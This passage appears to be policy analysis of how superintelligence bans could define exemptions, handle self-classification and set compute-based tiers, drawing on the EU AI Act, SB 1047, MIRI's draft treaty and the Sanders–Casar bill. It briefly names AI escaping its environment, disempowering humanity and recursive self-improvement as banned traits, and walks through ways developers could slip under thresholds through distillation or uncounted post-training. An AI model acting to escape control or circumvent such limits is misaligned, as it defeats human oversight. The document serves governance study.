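Suppose a ban exempts every system outside its definition, and a legislature borrows that definition from the European Commission, from Aguirre, or from Sanders and Casar. The Commission's test is for models, so it would apply to the language model inside the coding agent.

| System | European Commission | Keep the Future Human | Sanders and Casar, "match or exceed" |
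|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure model | Exempt: no language or image output | Exempt: expert-level but narrow | Exempt: one domain |
| Chess engine | Exempt: among the listed examples | Exempt: expert-level but narrow | Exempt: one domain |
| Weather model | Exempt: among the listed examples | Exempt: narrow and passive | Exempt: one domain |
| Coding agent | Not exempt: generates text, and code counts as text | Not exempt if it works alone; arguably exempt as a supervised assistant | Probably not exempt; arguable if the word is "exceed" |

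All three definitions clearly exempt the weather model, because it produces no language, covers one domain and takes no actions. Much scientific and industrial AI is probably similar, and the choice of definition hardly matters for such systems.

The three definitions classify coding agents differently because each depends on a different fact. The Commission's depends on what the model can generate and how much compute its training took, so the model's status stays the same whether a programmer checks every line or leaves it running for a week. Aguirre's depends on supervision. In Keep the Future Human, he lists "advanced coding assistants" as tool AI, but he also thought in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model, with the right tools, might already work at expert level in programming. An expert-level general model that someone leaves to work alone has all three of his properties. Under the Sanders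 and Casar wording, the answer depends on how well the agent performs outside programming, since an agent that could only write code would formally be no broader than the chess engine. But most coding agents run on general language models, so the sponsors' phrase "can easily be modified" would probably exclude them from the exemption.

Aguirre and the European guidelines agree on ordinary chess programs but seem to differ on MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess, Go, shogi and dozens of Atari games without being given the rules. Aguirre counts ordinary chess programs as narrow but MuZero as general-purpose. Under the guidelines, a model "trained specifically for playing chess or video games" would normally fall outside the general-purpose category, and MuZero seems to fit that description. Aguirre gives weight to the ability to learn new tasks, while the Commission's quick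 test gives weight to language. A drafter worried about systems that teach themselves new skills would want Aguirre's version.

The protein model is exempt in every column, but it would lose that status under the separate ban on precursor characteristics if an authority decided that predicting protein structures helps people design biological weapons. Whether such predictions help depends on what "help" means and on what the same people could do using a textbook instead.

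### Repairing a definition

Drafters can repair an exemption by excluding dangerous members of the exempt class. The AI Act does this for open-source models. According to the Commission, developers who release a model under a free and open-source license escape some transparency duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. A ban could likewise exempt protein models except those that can help someone make a pathogen or toxin. The exclusion has to be based on what a model can do, since the maker of a toxin model can always declare a medical purpose. It also needs a baseline, such as help "materially beyond" what people can already get from public sources, because otherwise it would cover AlphaFold and most of the exempt class.

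Anti-circumvention clauses target developers who comply with the wording of a definition but defeat its purpose. Sanders and Casar would punish anyone who tries to "circumvent" the prohibition, leaving courts to decide what that means. More specific clauses are easier to apply. Drafters can treat models that work together as one system, which would stop a company from splitting a forbidden system into exempt parts. They can also close the distillation gap by adding the large model's training compute to the small model's total, as Aguirre proposes. In the example above, the small model would then count as slightly more than 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 8 × 10²².

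The definition needs a separate clause on modified models. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company in Europe that modifies another's model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but it would be a poor rule for a ban, because giving an exempt model a forbidden ability may take far less than a third of the original compute, and a firm could make several changes in a row, each below the threshold.

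Developers can also dispute what they were trying to build. The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a draft treaty that defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out "the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a system for that. Under the draft, therefore, unauthorized AI development that breaks the treaty's limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An authority then has to prove that a company exceeded a limit, but not what the company intended or what the system could have done.

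The phrase "can easily be modified to" prevents a developer from switching off an ability, claiming the exemption and letting customers switch it back on. But "easily" is vague, since a change that is easy for a well-funded laboratory can be impossible for a hobbyist, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to understand. A drafter could define the word by effort, for instance as any change that uses less than 1 percent of the original training compute (the figure is only an illustration). The chess engine would stay exempt because no change that small would teach it law, but the drug-design model would not be exempt because it kept its other abilities.

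The same phrase would also exclude most general tool AI from the exemption. Connecting a chatbot to a browser and an email account takes an afternoon, so nearly every capable general chatbot "can easily be modified" to act on its own, and the exemption would cover little more than narrow AI. Removing the phrase would exempt chatbots that can quickly be turned into agents. A legislature that wants to keep general chatbots legal would therefore probably need to license them, with conditions on how companies connect and sell them.

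Drafters can also schedule revisions. The Commission promises to review its guidelines "as soon as it becomes necessary", which sets no date. A fixed date prompts a decision, but drafters must also specify what happens if nobody makes one. If the whole exemption expires, weather forecasters lose their legal protection, and legislators will probably rush to renew it without reading it closely. Drafters could instead have only the compute threshold drop to a lower default, since better training methods let developers get more ability from the same compute. The regulator could lower the threshold further at any time, but raising it would require a vote of the legislature.

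## Who decides that a system fits an exemption

Someone has to decide whether a particular system fits an exemption, even a well-worded one. Under self-classification, the developer decides this for its own system. Laws that rely on self-classification differ on whether the developer must tell anyone and whether it must wait for an official answer before going ahead.

### Four procedures

Under silent self-classification, the drug-design company in the earlier example could start training as soon as its lawyer decided the model was exempt and perhaps wrote an internal memo. The authority would learn about the model only if a customer complained, an employee talked or something went wrong.

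If the law adds registration, the company makes the same judgment but must enter the model and its ground for claiming the exemption in an official register before it starts. It does not have to wait for a reply. Officials then know the model exists and can ask for the memo. If the register is public, competitors and researchers can dispute the claim too.

A binding ruling on request suits a company that is unsure whether its model is exempt. The company describes the model and can rely on the answer as long as the description was true and the model stays the same. American tax authorities offer rulings of this kind. But requesting a ruling is voluntary, and a company that expects a "no" has a good reason not to ask.

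Under prior confirmation, no company may use the exemption until the authority agrees that its system qualifies. This is close to licensing, except that the authority only has to check whether the system belongs to the exempt class. It can confirm that a program is a chess engine without testing whether it is safe. That difference disappears when drafters define the exempt class by danger. If the exemption covers only protein models that cannot help someone make a toxin, officials have to test each model for that ability, as they would if they were licensing it.

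The EU's AI Act requires prior confirmation for live facial recognition. Police may use it in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person. A court or an independent authority must authorize each use beforehand, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. In an emergency, police may start without authorization, but they must apply for it within 24 hours. If they are refused, they must stop at once and delete the results.

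### California's limited duty exemption

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), was a safety bill by state senator Scott Wiener, not a ban. It placed duties on developers of "covered" models. In early drafts, these were models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or likely to perform as well as a model trained with that many operations in 2024. As introduced, according to the law firm Benesch, the bill required a "positive safety determination" from the developer. In April 2024, legislators renamed this a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional.

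To claim the exemption before training, a developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, allowing for a margin of safety and possible changes to the model after training. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or cause at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

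As a shortcut, a developer could also exempt a model that would be no more capable than one that plainly lacked such abilities, or than another exempt model. Allowing comparisons with other exempt models could have spread mistakes. If one company wrongly exempted a model, others could have exempted every weaker model by comparison with it, without an official having examined any of them.

Under the bill, a developer claimed the exemption by sending a new state office a certificate, under penalty of perjury, that gave the basis for its claim. It could then train the model without meeting most of the bill's other duties, such as building in the ability to shut the model down completely. A developer that could not claim the exemption before training could test the finished model and claim it then, filing the certificate up to 30 days after release.

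A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption in good faith stayed within the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the full duties. This protection did not cover an "unreasonable" exemption. In the California Legislature's draft of June 5, an exemption was unreasonable if the developer had overlooked a risk or a weakness in testing that a standards body, a testing organization or the developer of a comparable model had already identified. A company well ahead of its rivals would have found this test easier to pass, because fewer people could have identified a risk before it did.

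The June draft capped fines at 10 percent of the market price of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. It also limited the bill to models whose training compute cost more than $100 million, so the maximum first fine for the cheapest covered model would have been about $10 million. It replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "reasonable assurance", and added that the new phrase did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty".

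The California Legislature removed the exemption before both chambers passed the bill in late August. The final text applied the duties to every covered model and required a yearly outside audit from 2026 and a statement of compliance to the attorney general. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Even under that version, each developer would have determined for itself whether its model exceeded the compute and cost thresholds. An official can check that claim against computing invoices, but checking a claim about hazardous capabilities requires testing the model.

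### Narrow procedural tasks in the EU AI Act

The AI Act places heavy duties on systems for certain sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or judging creditworthiness. Article 6(3) exempts a system on that list if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. At least one of four conditions must also hold:

- The system performs a "narrow procedural task".
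- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles individuals is never exempt. A program that files job applications by date would probably be exempt, while one that ranks the applicants would not.

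Under the EU AI Act, the provider decides whether its system fits an exemption. As originally adopted, the Act required the provider to write down its reasoning before the system went on sale, give the document to authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. A provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the Act's duties can be fined.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of simplifications published in draft on November 19, 2025, would have removed the database entry and left only the internal document (Osborne Clarke, *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission*, 2026). An authority can request that document only if it knows the system exists, so the change would have come close to letting providers exempt their own systems without telling anyone. Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, kept registration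 in an altered form. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) dates the Council's vote to June 29, 2026.

The register also matters for keeping the exemption up to date. The Commission must delete any of the four conditions if "concrete and reliable evidence" shows that this is necessary to maintain protection, and such evidence is hard to collect about systems that nobody has listed. Providers have also had little official help. The Act required guidelines with practical examples by February 2, 2026, but they were still in draft when the Omnibus appeared in the EU's official journal on July 24, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). Lawmakers also postponed parts of the Act, so there is little evidence yet of how honestly providers classify their systems.

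### Food ingredients "generally recognized as safe"

The longest record of self-classification comes from American food law. In 1958 Congress required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new food additive was safe before selling it, but exempted substances "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) by qualified experts. Companies could therefore keep selling vinegar and baking powder without first proving to the FDA that they were safe.

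The exemption formally has a stricter standard than approval. The FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (1997) explains that a company relying on scientific studies needs evidence as good as approval of a food additive would require, and that this evidence must also be generally available and broadly accepted by experts. But the company decides for itself whether it has met the standard, and may then sell the substance without telling the agency.

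The FDA has tried other procedures. It used to write informal opinion letters, which did not bind it, and it revoked them in 1970. From 1972 companies could petition for a formal ruling, and the agency would invite public comments, review the evidence and issue a regulation. In 1997 it proposed replacing these rulings, which took a lot of staff time, with voluntary notices. In a notice, a company explains its reasoning, and the FDA replies either that it has no questions or that the evidence is insufficient.

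Nobody knows how many companies skip the notice. The FDA's 2026 impact analysis, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, cites a 2011 estimate of 1,000 undisclosed substances in human food. The FDA assumes there are 1,000 to 3,000 in human and animal food, not counting another 1,740 that a flavor industry panel has judged safe. Companies filed 1,309 notices between 1998 and March 2025. If the number of undisclosed substances is 2,000, the middle of the FDA's range, the agency has received notices for about 40 percent of the substances outside the flavor group.

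The agency had finished with 1,215 of those notices. It had no questions about 961 and found the evidence insufficient in 23 cases. In the other 231, the company asked it to stop evaluating. About a fifth therefore ended without a favorable letter. At that rate, about 400 of the 2,000 undisclosed substances would not get one either. The share could be higher among undisclosed substances, since a company with doubtful evidence has less reason to submit it, although some companies may withdraw a notice for reasons unrelated to safety.

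The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticized the arrangement in *FDA Should Strengthen Its Oversight of Food Ingredients* (2010). The FDA had not told companies how to document their decisions or checked whether they made them properly, and it had not systematically reconsidered older GRAS substances since the 1980s. The GAO recommended requiring companies to submit at least basic information. A follow-up, *Ten years post-GAO assessment, FDA remains uninformed of potentially harmful GRAS substances* (2020), found that the FDA had addressed only a few of the criticisms.

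In March 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told the FDA to explore ending self-affirmed GRAS status (NutraIngredients, *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications*, 2026). The rule the agency proposed in August 2026 is milder, because companies would have to file notices but could still start selling first (Hahn, Fawell and Hannah, *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notification requirement*, 2026). For substances already on the market when the rule takes effect, a company could instead file a short form within a year, giving the name and uses but no safety data. The proposal states no penalty for failing to file, and the FDA would only consider that failure as a factor when choosing which substances to review.

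In *A Regulatory Mirage*, a critique for the advocacy group Consumer Reports, Ronholm and Hansen (2026) argue that weak enforcement would leave disclosure "essentially voluntary". They also expect companies to rush new substances onto the market in time to use the short form. A superintelligence ban that spared existing models would similarly tempt developers to hurry to finish training before it took effect.

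A court may also strike down the proposal. The FDA said in 2016 that it lacked express authority to require notices, according to AGG's *Self-GRAS No More* (2026). A Senate bill, the Better Food Disclosure Act, could give the FDA that authority, according to Food Processing's *New Details Emerge on FDA's GRAS Rulemaking*. The public can comment on the proposed rule until December 9, 2026.

### Incentives to claim an exemption wrongly

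| | What the regulator receives | When | Cost of a wrong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 draft | Sworn certificate with reasons | When the developer claims the exemption, or up to 30 days after release if it claims after training | Full duties and a possible fine, unless the developer erred in good faith and reported it in time |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | Register entry, and the reasoning on request | Before sale | Full duties, and a fine for deliberate avoidance |
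| GRAS today | Nothing, unless the company volunteers a notice | At any time | Possible enforcement, if the FDA finds out |
| GRAS as proposed in 2026 | Notice with safety evidence, or a short form for older substances | Possibly after sales begin | Possible enforcement, but no stated penalty for failing to file |

Larger penalties and a higher chance of detection can partly substitute for each other. Suppose a false claim saves a developer $20 million and the authority has a 5 percent chance of discovering it. A developer that cares only about money will make the claim unless the penalty exceeds $400 million (20 ÷ 0.05). If registration raises the chance of discovery to 50 percent, a penalty of just over $40 million is enough. California's $10 million fine for the cheapest covered model would have been too small in either case, although an executive who signed a false certificate would also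 have risked prosecution for perjury.

Registration fails if the companies with the weakest claims can stay out of the register at little risk. Under the FDA's proposal, if a company with thin evidence files a notice, the agency may say so in a public letter, which it can use against the company later. If the company doesn't file, it is only somewhat more likely to be reviewed. A legislature could reverse this incentive by making registration a condition of the exemption, so that an unregistered system is illegal whether or not it would otherwise have qualified. Officials would then need to prove only that the system was unregistered, not what it can do.

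Filings are of limited use if nobody reads them. Ronholm and Hansen cite warnings from FDA staff that the agency lacks the people to handle mandatory notices. An AI register would still have some value without enough reviewers, because investigators could consult it after an accident and outsiders could search it.

### The case for self-classification

Self-classification is quick and cheap, and most claims are probably right. The FDA raised no questions about 79 percent of the notices it closed. It normally allows itself 180 days to answer a notice, and a translation program that waited that long could be out of date before anyone used it. The agency moved to voluntary notices in 1997 partly to concentrate on the questions that mattered most for public health.

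The authority saves more staff time by not checking each exemption as the number of exempt systems grows. If developers released 10,000 exempt AI tools a year and an official spent one working day on each, the authority would need about 45 people just to confirm that tools such as spam filters are exempt. Those people could otherwise examine the few models that might be dangerous.

Registering a system takes a developer little more time than self-classifying it without telling the regulator, because the form is short and the developer doesn't have to wait for anyone to read it. Self-classification without registration therefore makes sense mainly for systems so numerous and harmless that a list of them would be useless.

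The argument for speed is weakest where a wrong claim to an exemption cannot be undone. A food company can recall an ingredient, and a European provider can bring a misclassified hiring tool into line with the high-risk duties. SB 1047's grace period for honest mistakes ran until 30 days after training ended, by which time the dangerous model would already have existed and someone could have stolen a copy. If a system might be close to the ban's limit, the authority would have to confirm the exemption before training starts.

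## Tiered regimes: free below a threshold, licensed above it, banned at the top

A legislature that wants officials to check only the systems near a ban's limit has to sort systems by how close they are to it. Most detailed proposals sort them into tiers by compute, capability or use, and each tier has its own set of duties. Weak systems are exempt, stronger ones need a license, and the strongest are illegal.

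### Four designs

The table compares the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, the Sanders and Casar bill, and *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence.

| Design | Free | Registered or monitored | Needs approval | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | Training below 10²² FLOP; clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents | All larger clusters, including those that only run existing models | Training from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, which authorities also monitor | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; post-training above 10²³; research that advances toward superintelligence |
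| *A Narrow Path* | Systems below the regulator's limits that no ban covers | Activity in large data centers | Training above a compute limit; running a large data center; new uses of an approved model | Superintelligence; AI that improves AI; AI that can escape its environment; AI whose behavior its makers cannot bound |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Systems weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Training of systems strong in two of these | Release of systems strong in two; training and release of systems strong in all three | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP, or running above 10²⁰ FLOP per second |
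| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Systems below 10²⁵ operations that no ban covers | Frontier systems throughout their life | Systems at or above 10²⁵ operations, once a pause ends | Superintelligence; any system with a "precursor" trait |

The MIRI treaty sorts systems almost entirely by compute. In its middle band, a developer needs approval for a training run, and inspectors check that the run uses only approved methods, for example from a whitelist. A new algorithm would count as evidence of forbidden research. The research rules also restrict the bottom tier, so a university that tried a new training method with 10²⁰ FLOP might break them despite being far below the compute threshold. Scher and colleagues want those rules to cover as little as possible, with explicit exemptions for safe, narrow AI. The presumption described earlier, that unauthorized developers are aiming at superintelligence,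 supports these limits.

The treaty sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which means further training of a finished model, for instance on mathematics problems with known answers. Many existing models already took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If their owners could use another 10²⁴ FLOP on each, they could improve the world's strongest models without starting a forbidden run. Under the 10²³ limit, the owner of a model like DeepSeek-R1 could add only about 2.5 percent to its original training compute.

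Aguirre sorts mainly by capability. Under his three-part test, a system strong in only one property can be trained freely, although a national authority may want a say in its release if the use is risky. A developer of a system strong in two properties must register the training and get approval for release. For a system strong in all three, the authority must also approve a safety plan before training begins. His design therefore allows expert-level autonomous general AI in principle, but only with evidence that would be very hard to produce. Compute caps apply on top of these tiers as a backstop, and only an international agreement could lift them.

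ControlAI relies more on outright bans, which it wants to last 20 years. A later treaty would reserve the highest band of compute for a single international laboratory, excluding companies and national projects.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's text as covering systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, so Sanders and Casar seem to have dropped the disputed word "match" from the definition. The text also covers any system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

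The middle tier starts at 10²⁵ operations. Stan reports that work on these "advanced" systems would stop at once and could resume when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president who disliked the department could not end the pause by leaving its posts empty, because that would prolong it.

According to Stan, once work resumed, developers and sellers of these systems would need a departmental charter to operate, in addition to the development plans and release approvals described earlier. Because the department would license the company separately from approving the model, it could refuse a safe-looking model from a developer it did not trust. A company that broke the prohibitions would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", and they compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

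The bill's other ban has no compute threshold. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, quotes the text as defining a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and one that concerns circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. It would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of these traits, and deployment includes use inside the company. The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so a developer that ignored signs of a precursor trait could be prosecuted even if it didn't intend to create one.

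Reason objects that this would outlaw the leading laboratories' current models. In their own press release, the sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. If that is accurate, the objection is right. And if every model above 10²⁵ operations already has a forbidden trait, the department would have nothing left to license.

The middle tier could still work if developers removed the forbidden abilities before applying for approval. According to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as conducting unauthorized cyberattacks. A developer could perhaps remove a model's hacking skills this way. Removing the ability to speed up AI research would be harder, since most of that work is ordinary programming, and a model that can't program would lose much of its commercial value.

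In November 2026, Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI in repeated rounds, and thought that some Republicans might support it. According to Reason, the September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it, so a narrower bill would first have to distinguish a programmer's assistant from an automated researcher.

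### What the thresholds mean in parameters and chips

The approximation C ≈ 6 × N × D translates these limits into models. With 70 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens it gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

so a model of that size would just reach the MIRI treaty's ban.

| Training compute | A model that reaches it | What the figure triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 1 billion parameters, 1.7 trillion tokens | Approval and monitoring in the MIRI treaty |
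| 10²⁴ | 70 billion parameters, 2.4 trillion tokens | Ban in the MIRI treaty |
| 10²⁵ | 400 billion parameters, 4.2 trillion tokens | Pause, then approval, in the Sanders and Casar bill |
| 10²⁷ | 4 trillion parameters, 42 trillion tokens | Ban in *Keep the Future Human* |

The compute thresholds for the two training bans differ by a factor of 1,000. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The MIRI treaty would forbid anyone to train a new model with even a twentieth of that, while Aguirre's cap would allow about 50 times as much. Much of the difference arises because Scher and colleagues use their compute limit to stop progress altogether, whereas Aguirre expects his capability tiers to catch most dangerous systems well below the cap.

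A law that used the formula would have to specify which parameters count, because many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. DeepSeek's V3, the basis of R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if only active parameters count, but 6 × 10²⁵ if all of them do, which would wrongly put the model above the bill's line. A law that limits the operations actually performed avoids this problem.

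The limit on clusters makes the MIRI treaty's compute limit easier to enforce. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in a common number format, and training runs often achieve about half of that. Sixteen chips would then perform 8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Someone with an unmonitored cluster of that size, which Scher and colleagues price at about $500,000 in 2025, could reach the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴. Lower-precision arithmetic could halve those times. Ten hidden clusters linked over the internet could in principle reach the ban threshold in about five months, which helps explain why the treaty would also have governments locate existing chips and track new ones.

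### How a threshold ages

A compute limit becomes more permissive as researchers find ways to get the same ability from less training. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated the speed of this in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), using models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If a capability takes C₀ today and the halving time is h months, then after t months it takes

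C₀ ÷ 2^(t/h)

If h is eight months, the compute needed to reach a given capability halves three times in two years, an eightfold drop. A developer that stayed at 10²⁴ FLOP could by then build a model that would have taken 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the law passed. A model as capable as DeepSeek-R1, which took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, could be trained within the limit after 16 months.

| Halving time | What a fixed 10²⁴ limit allows after two years, in today's compute | Time until it allows what takes 10²⁶ today |
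|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 years |
| 8 months | 8 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 years |
| 14 months | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.8 years |

More recently, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that most of the measured gains came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. They concluded that progress for small models had been much slower than people had assumed. If that continues, a low limit like the MIRI treaty's will become outdated more slowly than the eight-month figure implies, but a high one like Aguirre's may not.

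On the other hand, AI now helps to do AI research, so a halving time based on work that people did up to 2023 could easily be too long for 2027. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, Reason reports. The estimate does not measure training efficiency.

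A regulator could lower the limit as fast as efficiency improves, but this works only for a while. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, halved every eight months, would fall to 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP after ten years. The unmonitored cluster of 16 chips could perform that much computation in about an hour, so enforcing the limit would mean inspecting ordinary offices and universities.

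This is why the treaty's most intrusive provision restricts research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors could enforce the restriction through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. They point to existing limits on nuclear and chemical weapons research, but the comparison is weaker for AI, where much of the relevant knowledge is already public and an experiment can be a few hundred lines of code. Still, if the restriction only doubled the halving time to 16 months, the limit would fall to about 5.5 × 10²¹ after ten years, which the same cluster would reach in about eight days. A compute limit without any control on research probably can't support a ban meant to last for decades.

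### Distillation and compute at run time

Distillation can move a system down two tiers, depending on what the law counts. Suppose a developer uses the 70-billion-parameter model above as a teacher to generate 200 billion tokens of answers, then trains a new 8-billion-parameter model on them. Generating a token takes about 2 × N operations, a third of what it takes to train a model of the same size on that token.

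- Training the small model takes 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Under the MIRI treaty's numbers, this would be free.
- Generating the answers takes another 2.8 × 10²² FLOP. If the law includes it, the total is 3.8 × 10²² and the developer needs approval.
- Training the teacher took 10²⁴ FLOP. If the law includes that too, as Aguirre proposes, the small model is over the limit and illegal.

The last method closes the gap but catches many harmless products, because developers commonly use large models to produce training data for small ones. A spelling checker trained on a frontier model's corrections would have that model's compute added to its own. Drafters could exempt student models that do only one task, but they would again need to define narrow AI.

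Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it work longer on each question. A short answer of 500 tokens from the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 7 × 10¹³ operations. If the model writes out 20,000 tokens of reasoning, repeats this 1,000 times and picks the best result, it uses 40,000 times as many operations. It may then solve problems it could not solve before, but it stays in the same tier because its training compute has not changed.

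Aguirre's second cap, 10²⁰ operations per second, addresses this. It equals the output of about 100,000 H100 chips at full speed, enough for the 70-billion-parameter model to produce some 700 million tokens per second. The cap would therefore affect only enormous systems or very large teams of agents. It would also need a rule for when a thousand cooperating agents count as one system.

In the MIRI treaty, inspectors would monitor chips partly to check whether they are running existing models or training new ones. Modern post-training makes the two hard to tell apart, because a model attempts a problem many times, which looks like ordinary use, before the developer adjusts its parameters toward the attempts that succeeded. If a law counts only the adjustments, a developer can do most of the computation without it counting toward the limit. Counting the attempts as well would make the 10²³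 post-training limit considerably stricter.

### Who may move a threshold

Efficiency gains loosen a fixed limit, so a procedure that makes every change equally difficult favors developers. Senator Josh Hawley's S. 2938, a 2025 bill on testing advanced AI, shows how this can happen. It covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Secretary of Energy can replace that definition only through a rule that Congress approves, according to the bill tracker CongressDocket. Requiring approval makes it harder for a secretary to raise the limit as a favor to industry, but equally hard to lower it to keep up with better algorithms. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a limit of 10²⁶ operations set in September 2025 would by December 2026 allow systems as capable as those that took about 3.7 × 10²⁶ operations to train when the limit was set.

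The EU's AI Act instead lets the European Commission amend its 10²⁵ threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, subject to objection by Parliament or the Council. That is faster, but a Commission under pressure to help European companies could also raise the threshold. Under the MIRI treaty, an executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues favor a small number of parties because it makes the rules easier to modify. Two governments could tighten a limit within weeks if they agreed, or loosen it just as quickly if both wanted to resume the race.

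The asymmetric procedure suggested earlier, which lets a regulator lower a threshold on its own but not raise it, would suit a ban better. Under a treaty, the other parties would have to agree to any increase. A statute could also lower the threshold on a schedule, say by half every eight months, unless the regulator published evidence that efficiency was improving more slowly. The bill's threshold of 10²⁵ would then reach 10²⁴ in a little over two years. Developers would have a reason to reveal their efficiency gains, or the lack of them, because the limit would keep falling on schedule if they said nothing. But small companies would fall into the licensing tier without having done anything new, and the authority's workload would grow every year.

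### Compute as a measure of danger

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that smaller models often outperform older, larger ones. The calculations above support much of this, and the biological models above show that a dangerous system can be small. Defenders of thresholds mostly accept this but reply, as Schuett and colleagues do, that compute is only a first filter.

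That reply works well for the boundary between free and licensed systems, where a mistake means unnecessary paperwork or a missed review, but less well for the boundary of a ban. Unless a carve-out applied, the MIRI treaty would ban a harmless model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP without giving its developer a chance to show that it was harmless. Scher and colleagues would accept that loss because they doubt that anyone can test reliably for dangerous capabilities. Someone with more confidence in the tests would want a license requirement there instead of a ban.

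Drafters can cover dangerous small models without lowering the threshold for everyone. Under the AI Act, the European Commission may treat a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold. The precursor ban in the Sanders and Casar bill does something similar, but it moves a small model straight from the free tier to the forbidden one. A protein model that helped design a biological weapon could go from legal to criminal without its developer ever having a chance to apply for approval. Moving the model into the licensing tier instead would give officials time to examine it, and they could still refuse a license.

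### Lost benefits and foreign competition

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington technology think tank, criticized the Sanders and Casar bill the day they announced it. In ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026), he called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families.

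How much medicine would lose depends on the tier. ESM3, at just over 10²⁴ FLOP, is well below the bill's line, so a successor several times larger could escape the pause if it did not help anyone design a biological weapon. Under the MIRI treaty, the same successor would need a carve-out. For existing general models, the bill is stricter than the treaty. The treaty is meant to preserve access to current AI applications, so hospitals could keep using today's chatbots. The bill's precursor ban would make it a crime to possess those models, going by the sponsors' own description of them. Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI is true of small specialized systems, but it does not answer Castro on general models, which may contribute to research in ways that no narrow tool can.

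ITIF also argues that an American ban would give China a strategic advantage without eliminating the risks. Sponsors answer that the bill would commit the United States to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere. Roll Call reports that some industry critics want such an agreement before any mandatory pause at home. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country.

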